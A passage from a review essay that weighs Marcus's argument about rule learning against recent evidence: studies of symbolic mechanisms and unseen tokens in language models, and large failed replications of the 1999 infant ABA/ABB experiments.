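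*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, a more recent conference paper by Wessel (2026), suggests that the model has this machinery before it is given any examples. Wessel traced the three stages in three families of models. With no examples to show which rule applied, accuracy was 1%, but patching in activity from a prompt with a different number of examples raised it to 56%. With one example, patching raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. A second version of the abstract, titled *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, adds that patches for the induction stage worked even between prompts with no tokens in common.

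Russin and colleagues offer a possible explanation for such quick learning. They suggest that training on text is partly "learning to learn", because a model has to pick up many patterns from context to predict what comes next.

### How varied the training has to be

Yang and colleagues acknowledged that attention might be an innate advantage, since a transformer starts with a way to compare items. Li and Webb tested this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) by training networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. The networks received one complete sequence and the first two tokens of another, and had to supply the last token.

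Li and Webb calculated the average difference between a network's activity at the end of complete ABA sequences and at the end of complete ABB sequences. They added this difference to the activity for new prompts and measured the flip rate, the proportion of prompts for which the network switched to the other rule's answer. A high flip rate suggests that the network represents the rule separately from the tokens.

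| What they varied | Less varied training | More varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 prompts: near 0% | 100,000 prompts: 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 tokens or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Tokens that always had the same role | All of them: near 0% | None: 98% |

In one version of the experiment in the last row, half the tokens appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B, and the test reversed these roles. This is a useful test of whether a network has learned a relation between positions, because the tokens are familiar but their roles are new. With 100 tokens, the networks failed because they had learned which tokens go in which position, but with a much larger vocabulary they passed.

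The effect of the number of prompts is harder to interpret. The vocabulary in that experiment had 10,000 tokens, and 200 prompts with four different tokens each can include at most 800 of them, so most of the test tokens had never occurred in training. By Marcus's argument, a model should fail on such tokens whatever the effect of variety. With 100,000 prompts, each token appears about 40 times.

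Li and Webb were surprised to find that a network without attention did just as well. This fully connected network, which received all the tokens at once, reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. It needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Li and Webb concluded that the variety of the data, not the architecture, drives the development of symbolic mechanisms.

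That conclusion is a little too strong. Their fully connected network still looked up every token's code in one table, so "wo" had the same code in every position, and it used the same table to choose its answer. Marcus's one-hot networks had neither advantage. The experiment is good evidence that attention is unnecessary when a network shares its codes in this way and has trained on all the tokens, but it does not show that architecture makes no difference.

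### Why a nonsense word is not new enough

"Ptest" and "ilege" are tokens in Llama's vocabulary, although they look like nonsense. Each has its own trained embedding and appeared inside longer words in Llama's training data. A newly invented word is also made of familiar pieces. A model might receive "blicket" as "bl" and "icket", or as single letters if its vocabulary had no longer pieces that fit. If tokens are the features, a new word in an ordinary prompt is therefore almost always inside the training space as Marcus defined it.

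The number of tokens in a word also depends on the model. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, a 2026 study of rules in invented languages, compared 13 ways of dividing text into tokens and reports between 0.46 and 1.04 tokens per character for the material used to test one of the rules. The same invented word can therefore be two or three familiar pieces for one model and a series of separate letters for another.

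A strict test of Marcus's claim needs tokens that never occurred in training. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *To See the Unseen*. They trained small transformers on logic problems, kept 100 tokens out of training, and then used those tokens as symbols in the test. A typical problem gives the rule "if A then B" and the fact A, and asks whether B is true. The model has to write out its reasoning before answering, so it must copy the symbols.

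The standard transformer solved problems with familiar symbols but failed if even one symbol was new. It had learned never to produce the unused tokens, so it left the new symbol out of its reasoning or replaced it with a familiar one. Marcus described a very similar failure in 1998.

Lazić and colleagues also found a problem that Marcus had not. During training, the codes of the unused tokens became almost identical. They proved, for ordinary gradient descent, that if $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the output codes of two unused tokens, one training step changes the distance between them as follows:

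$$\|W_i - W_j\|_{\text{new}} \le \left(1 - \eta\lambda + \eta r^2 p\right)\|W_i - W_j\|_{\text{old}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay (a common method of pulling all weights towards 0), $r$ limits the size of the activity that reaches the output, and $p$ is the highest probability the model gives to either token. Once the model has learned to avoid both tokens, $p$ is close to 0 and the distance shrinks at every step. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, for example, less than 1% of the distance would remain after 5,000 steps.

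In Marcus's networks, the input weights for "wo" and "fe" kept their different random starting values. Many transformers use the same table of codes for input and output, so once the output codes for "wo" and "fe" merge, the model can barely distinguish the two syllables as inputs.

Lazić and colleagues tried several repairs, including "copy attention", a set of extra heads that pass the original input codes directly to the output.

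| Change to the transformer | One new symbol | All symbols new |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails |
| Copy attention | Succeeds after training on 9,600 symbols | Fails |
| All codes fixed at their random starting values | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| All codes reset to random values every 100 steps | Succeeds with enough variety or copy attention | Succeeds with enough variety or copy attention |

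Models with copy attention that had trained on 600 or 2,400 symbols could also handle one new symbol early in training, but they later lost this ability, as Elman's network had with "boy". *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) reports that a transformer learning an artificial grammar generalised broadly at an early stage. It ranked some combinations it had never seen above some it had, but only if the new word belonged to the right category, so the rule it followed was about categories rather than identity.

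The strict test supports Marcus's narrower claim, since a standard transformer trained in the usual way fails on tokens it has never used. It does not support the claim that only built-in variables can help, because using fixed codes was enough even without copy attention. However, Lazić and colleagues found that fixed codes made small transformers considerably worse at predicting ordinary text.

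They also found signs of merged codes in Gemma 3, a family of Google language models whose vocabulary includes 99 tokens deliberately left unused. On a scale where 1 means that two codes point in the same direction, the unused tokens in the smallest model had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest model the figures were 0.24 and 0.01. When the researchers trained the smallest model on logic problems, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the unused tokens as symbols, but fewer than 500 with adjectives or letters. This shows that the unused tokens are hard to learn, but not whether Gemma could complete an ABA pattern with them before any such training, which would be the closest equivalent of Marcus's test.

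In a smaller experiment, Lazić and colleagues built new symbols from familiar letters, which is more like giving a language model a nonsense word. The transformers did well with new combinations of the lengths they had trained on, but worse when a symbol was even one letter longer. Models trained on symbols of up to two or three letters tended to cut longer ones short. New symbols made from familiar letters can therefore also lead to errors, although Marcus's equations do not predict this. The models were small and had no other training.

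The strict test is also more demanding than the infant experiments, because the infants had already heard speech sounds like those in "wo" and "fe". A language model given familiar tokens in a new arrangement is closer to the infants' situation than one given a token it has never used. The comparison is still loose, because a language model is trained on far more words than an infant has heard.

### Marcus on language models

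Marcus has continued to apply the 1998 argument to language models. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM in 2025, discusses a paper by Apple researchers about the failures of models that reason step by step. Marcus wrote that the paper "echoes and amplifies the training distribution argument" he had made since 1998, that networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down beyond it. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he blames the "localism" of how networks learn, which seems to be another name for training independence. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said that language models closely approximate how people use language, but that approximating a function is not the same as learning it.

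In December 2025, Marcus called language models useful, but mainly as preparation for a future artificial general intelligence (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, he calls for systems that combine neural networks with symbols and with models of how the world works.

The argument has changed since 1998, when the training space had a precise boundary. An input fell outside it only if it had feature values that did not appear in training. A puzzle written in ordinary English has no such values, so the 1998 argument does not predict that a language model will fail it. A failure on such a puzzle may be a serious weakness, but it needs another explanation. Failures in 2025 are also a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

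"Outside the training distribution" is also much harder to define than "outside the training space". In *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a participant replies to a similar claim by Howard, an AI researcher, by asking what could count as outside if a model can recombine everything that people have written in arbitrarily abstract ways. After a model fails, one can always decide that the task must have been outside. This is a good objection to the broader version of Marcus's argument, which needs some way to identify such tasks in advance. That is possible for Lazić's unused tokens, but not for most of the puzzles in this debate.

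Yang and colleagues replied more directly, saying that their results conflict with Marcus's view in *The Algebraic Mind* that networks need innate machinery for handling symbols. But they thought the results could vindicate the older claim that human-like reasoning requires symbols of some kind, because the models seemed to succeed only by developing their own.

Marcus had already answered the first point in a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, where he says he had never ruled out that symbol manipulation is learned. *The Algebraic Mind* had called this unlikely but not impossible. He adds that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid", because how a system came to use symbols is a separate question from whether it uses them. His description of the book is fair, though his 1998 paper had gone further and concluded that the machinery had to be innate.

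The essay divides systems into those that start with symbol manipulation, those that start without it but can acquire it, and those that cannot fully acquire it even with suitable training. In 2022 Marcus put deep learning in the third group, with some caveats. His standard was the full machinery of symbol manipulation, working reliably. Three types of attention head that complete ABA sequences are only a small part of that machinery. But the models of 2024 had learned to apply identity rules to familiar tokens, which puts them in the second group for that task.

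## Two large replications with infants, 2022 and 2026

By 2024 language models could extend patterns like ABA to new arrangements of familiar tokens, but it had become doubtful whether seven-month-olds could extend them to new syllables. For more than twenty years after the 1999 experiments, nobody published an exact replication. Then a Dutch team repeated Experiment 2 with the original recordings, and an international group ran a much larger version with new recordings. Neither study found any sign that infants had learned the patterns.

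| | Experiment 2, 1999 | Dutch replication, 2022 | International replication, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants analysed | 16 | 96 | 650 |
| Age | 7 months | 7 months | 5 to 12 months |
| Laboratories | 1 | 4 | 30 |
| Syllables | Synthetic | The same recordings | New, from natural speech |
| Consistent sentences (seconds) | 5.6 | 6.52 | 6.03 |
| Inconsistent sentences (seconds) | 7.35 | 6.60 | 6.07 |

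### The original recordings

Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, tested infants in Amsterdam, Leiden, Nijmegen and Utrecht. They obtained the original sound files and kept the ABA and ABB sentences, two-minute familiarisation, head-turn procedure and 12 test trials. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan and agreed to publish the results before anyone knew them. Claartje Levelt, a member of the team, explains in Leiden University's *Researchers debunk earlier study* (2022) that this matters because journals tend to prefer significant results.

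The infants listened to the inconsistent sentences for 0.08 seconds longer on average (p = 0.70), compared with 1.75 seconds longer in 1999. The data were about three times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one (a Bayes factor of about 3), which counts as moderate evidence for no effect.

The range of plausible values for the true difference is more informative. In the team's main model, it runs from −0.69 to 0.84 seconds, which rules out an effect as large as the original for infants like these, but not a small one. For example, the average effect of 0.25 in the meta-analysis by Rabagliati and colleagues would be about 0.6 seconds here, which is within that range, because the infants' looking times had a spread of about 2.3 seconds.

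Two of the laboratories had technical faults. In Nijmegen the test sentences did not play in random order for any of the 17 infants, and in Leiden the equipment failed to record the last three trials for 10 infants. These faults probably did not hide a large effect, because the 59 infants in the other two laboratories listened to the inconsistent sentences only about 0.1 seconds longer on average.

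Geambașu and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that their infants could not learn the rules algebraically. This goes too far, since infants can learn a pattern without listening longer to sentences that break it. But the original claim also rested on a difference in listening times, so without that difference there is no evidence for the claim in these infants.

### Thirty laboratories

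ManyBabies is an international network of infant laboratories that repeat well-known experiments together. For *ManyBabies 3*, also a registered report, 30 laboratories tested 839 infants from 16 countries in 2023 and early 2024. Equipment faults, experimenters' mistakes, fussiness and other problems reduced the number to 650.

Some of the researchers had helped establish or explain the effect. Scott Johnson had published infant studies with Marcus, Casey Lew-Williams had worked on the meta-analysis, Judit Gervain had run the newborn studies, and Sylvain Sirois had built one of the early networks. Others came from the Dutch team and expected another null result. To keep such expectations from biasing the results, the analysts wrote and tested their code with the labels for consistent and inconsistent sentences scrambled.

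The team recorded new syllables from a male speaker, using sounds that occur in many languages. Infants heard sentences such as "fe ka fe" in training and "lo ni lo" or "lo ni ni" at test. Every syllable had nearly the same length, pitch and loudness, and the A and B syllables in a sentence never shared a consonant or vowel. Some laboratories used the head-turn procedure. The rest played the sentences while the infant looked at a checkerboard on a single screen, and an experimenter or an eye-tracker recorded how long the infant looked.

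Before the study began, the team simulated it 1,000 times with 400 infants. An effect of 0.1 gave a significant result in 93% of the simulations. The team put the effects in the three original experiments at 1.13, 0.76 and 1.19. So even with 400 infants, the study would probably have detected an effect about an eighth as large as the one in Experiment 2.

The replication detected no difference in how long infants listened to the consistent and inconsistent sentences. They listened longer to the inconsistent sentences on seven of the 12 test trials and to the consistent ones on the other five. The estimate was precise enough to show that infants listened to the inconsistent sentences for at most about 3% longer on average, or roughly 0.2 seconds, compared with 31% longer in the original experiment. This rules out an effect as large as the original or the meta-analysis average under these conditions.

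The team reported a Bayes factor of about 30 in favour of no effect. That number deserves little weight, because it depends on which effect sizes the alternative hypothesis allows.

The team's software settings treated every effect size, however large, as equally plausible, which made the result depend on the unit of measurement. The team analysed natural logarithms of the looking times, but base-10 logarithms would have given a factor of about 68 from the same data. The narrow range of possible effects doesn't have this problem, so it is the better evidence.

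Age, exposure to other languages and the testing method made no detectable difference. Thirty of the 31 samples (one laboratory supplied two) showed no significant effect. The exception was a group of 15 infants in Italy, and with 31 tests, chance alone would produce one or two such results. Results also varied between samples no more than chance would predict, so there is no sign that only some laboratories had found the right conditions.

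The result for age is also evidence against the idea that opposite preferences cancelled out. In Hunter and Ames's model, older infants should switch to novelty sooner. If the younger infants had preferred consistent sentences and the older ones inconsistent sentences, the average could have been zero, but the analysis would have shown a change with age. Preferences could still have cancelled out if infants of the same age were at different stages.

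Because of a technical error, one laboratory played the training sentences for four minutes instead of two, but its 31 infants still showed no significant preference. There was also no effect in the first four test trials, before the infants had begun to tire.

Neither large study found the general preference for neighbouring repetitions that Geambasu had reported, but *ManyBabies 3* provides weaker evidence against this preference than against rule learning. In this design, a preference for ABB amounts to a preference for inconsistent sentences after ABA training and consistent ones after ABB training. The statistical model had a separate term for each of these descriptions, which made both terms hard to estimate. The range of possible values for the ABB preference was about five times as wide as the range for the main effect.

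### The same infants six months later

Wagner, Wermelinger and colleagues (2026), in *Stability in Infant Rule‐Learning?*, retested infants from the Zurich laboratory about six months after their first visit, when they were 11 to 18 months old. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher score means the infant looked longer during inconsistent sentences. The average score was 0.499 on the first visit and 0.506 on the second, with 74 usable results each time. Only the second visit is new evidence, because the larger study already included the first.

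The team also checked whether the same infants scored high on both visits, as they might if some had the ability and others lacked it. Among the 66 infants with two usable results, those who scored well above average on the first visit scored only about 0.01 above average on the second, compared with a usual spread between infants of 0.07. Wagner and colleagues call this very weak evidence of stability at best.

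They suggest that infants may not form such rules in this task, or that the task may mostly measure passing states such as tiredness and attention. The follow-up can't show which explanation is right, because infants change a lot in half a year and their scores could change for many reasons. Another ManyBabies project is retesting infants after one week, which should give a clearer answer.

### Defences of the original result

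Marcus gave the ManyBabies team permission to analyse the original recordings, but he does not seem to have published a reply to either replication. Most of the defences come from the replicators.

One possible explanation is that the new syllables were at fault. The syllables in the original recordings sounded different from the new ones and from what their spelling suggests. "Di" sounded like "die" and "wi" like "why", while "le" and "li" both sounded like "lee", so "le li le" was almost one syllable repeated three times. The spelling therefore doesn't reliably show whether vowel height provided a cue. The syllables also varied in length. Both ABA test sentences had a long-short-long rhythm, as did nine of the 16 ABA training sentences, though the pattern was slight in some of those nine.

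Infants in 1999 might have used such differences, which the ManyBabies team removed. But the Dutch infants heard the original recordings, which had these differences, and showed no effect. The ManyBabies team adds that other researchers had reported rule learning with syllables of equal length and pitch. If infants need a helpful rhythm to succeed, their success is also poor evidence that they learned a rule that works with any syllables.

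Levelt acknowledged a different problem, that the Dutch study played English sounds to Dutch infants. The infants in 1999 lived in the United States and had probably heard a lot of English. Geambașu and colleagues suggest that two minutes may be too short for infants to get used to unfamiliar sounds and also notice how they are arranged. This explanation is reasonable, but it can't account for the result of *ManyBabies 3*, which used syllables with sounds chosen to suit all the infants' languages.

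Defending the original finding therefore requires a separate explanation for each replication, which is possible but less convincing than a single explanation. No large study has yet played the original recordings to infants learning English.

The group in *ManyBabies 3* that most closely matched the original experiment was 19 English-learning seven-month-olds tested with the head-turn procedure, though with the new syllables. They showed no significant effect (p = 0.51). If an infant's looking times for the two patterns correlate at 0.5, a group this size would detect an effect of 0.76 about 88% of the time, but an effect of 0.25 only about 18%. The result is evidence against an effect of the original size in such infants, but provides little evidence about a small one.

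Looking time may also be too crude a measure. It did show infants losing interest over the 12 trials, and the first ManyBabies project used the same methods to confirm that infants prefer the way adults talk to babies. But that preference is easier to detect because it doesn't depend on learning anything in the laboratory. ManyBabies 4, which repeated another well-known infant study, also found no effect, as Michael Frank reports in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024). Several famous findings may have been wrong, or large collaborations may miss subtle effects, though the first project's success is some evidence against the second explanation.

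Brain measurements could avoid the problem of preferences, and ManyBabies researchers are now trying them, along with measurements of pupil size. *Reproducibility of infant fNIRS studies* (Gemignani, de la Cruz-Pavía and colleagues, 2023) combined 23 near-infrared studies of infants' brain responses to such patterns. In one version of the analysis, infants' brains responded to sequences with repetitions, but the response was only 0.08 larger than for sequences without them, and the true difference could have been zero. These studies also tested whether infants can tell repetition from no repetition, which is easier than telling ABA from ABB, so they don't yet confirm the 1999 result.

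The ManyBabies team also raises the possibility that infants themselves have changed. Today's infants grow up in different surroundings from those of the 1990s, and the kinds of families who volunteer for studies may have changed too. Nobody can test this now. But an ability that disappeared within 25 years because of such changes would hardly be a basic part of how children learn language.

### The experiment nobody has repeated at scale

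Both replications compared ABA with ABB. The ManyBabies team chose this comparison to study the difference between neighbouring and separated repetitions. Experiment 3, the strongest of the three, compared AAB with ABB, so it has had no replication on this scale. The nearest thing to a repeat is the unsuccessful pilot test that Gerken mentioned in a footnote.

The new results make success in Experiment 3 seem unlikely, but they don't rule it out. An infant who had learned the whole pattern, or had only compared the last two syllables, should have passed both kinds of test. Only an infant who compared just the first two syllables could tell AAB from ABB but not ABA from ABB.

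The original results also still need an explanation. Levelt points to small samples and journals' preference for positive findings, which can explain why a chance result gets published. But chance is a very poor explanation for a preference that 46 of the 48 infants shared. Either the effect was real under those conditions, or something in the procedure or the selection of infants produced it. The published details aren't enough to tell which.

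### Which steps of the argument need infants

Marcus's case against standard networks requires only that some people, whether infants or adults, can extend a pattern to new items. Adults did so in experiments by Christiansen's and Endress's teams. A simple recurrent network with a one-hot code and no relevant earlier training cannot do this, so it remains a poor model of adults whether or not infants can.

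The argument about origins does depend on infant results. Adults have had years of speech, music and schooling in which to learn to notice repetition, so their success can't show that the ability is innate or even that it comes early. Without the 1999 results, Pinker's claim that rule formation is "there from the start" has to rely on other infant studies and on the newborns' responses to neighbouring repetitions. The proposal that infants use such rules to begin learning grammar also requires that infants have them. Geambașu and colleagues point out that children eventually learn grammatical rules and so must become able to generalise at some point, but these experiments no longer show when.

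Neither replication tested the step from generalisation to variables, so it is no stronger or weaker than before.

The null results weaken the objection that neural networks need far more examples than the infants of 1999 apparently did. Adults can also learn a pattern in minutes, but only after decades of experience, so it is fairer to compare a network that has had a lot of earlier training with an adult than with a seven-month-old.

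Shultz, Altmann and others built early networks to reproduce a preference that the 746 infants in the two replications did not show. Marcus's own recurrent network could not distinguish consistent from inconsistent sentences, so it fits those infants' results better. This doesn't count in its favour, because it would also fail as a model of adults, who can do the task.
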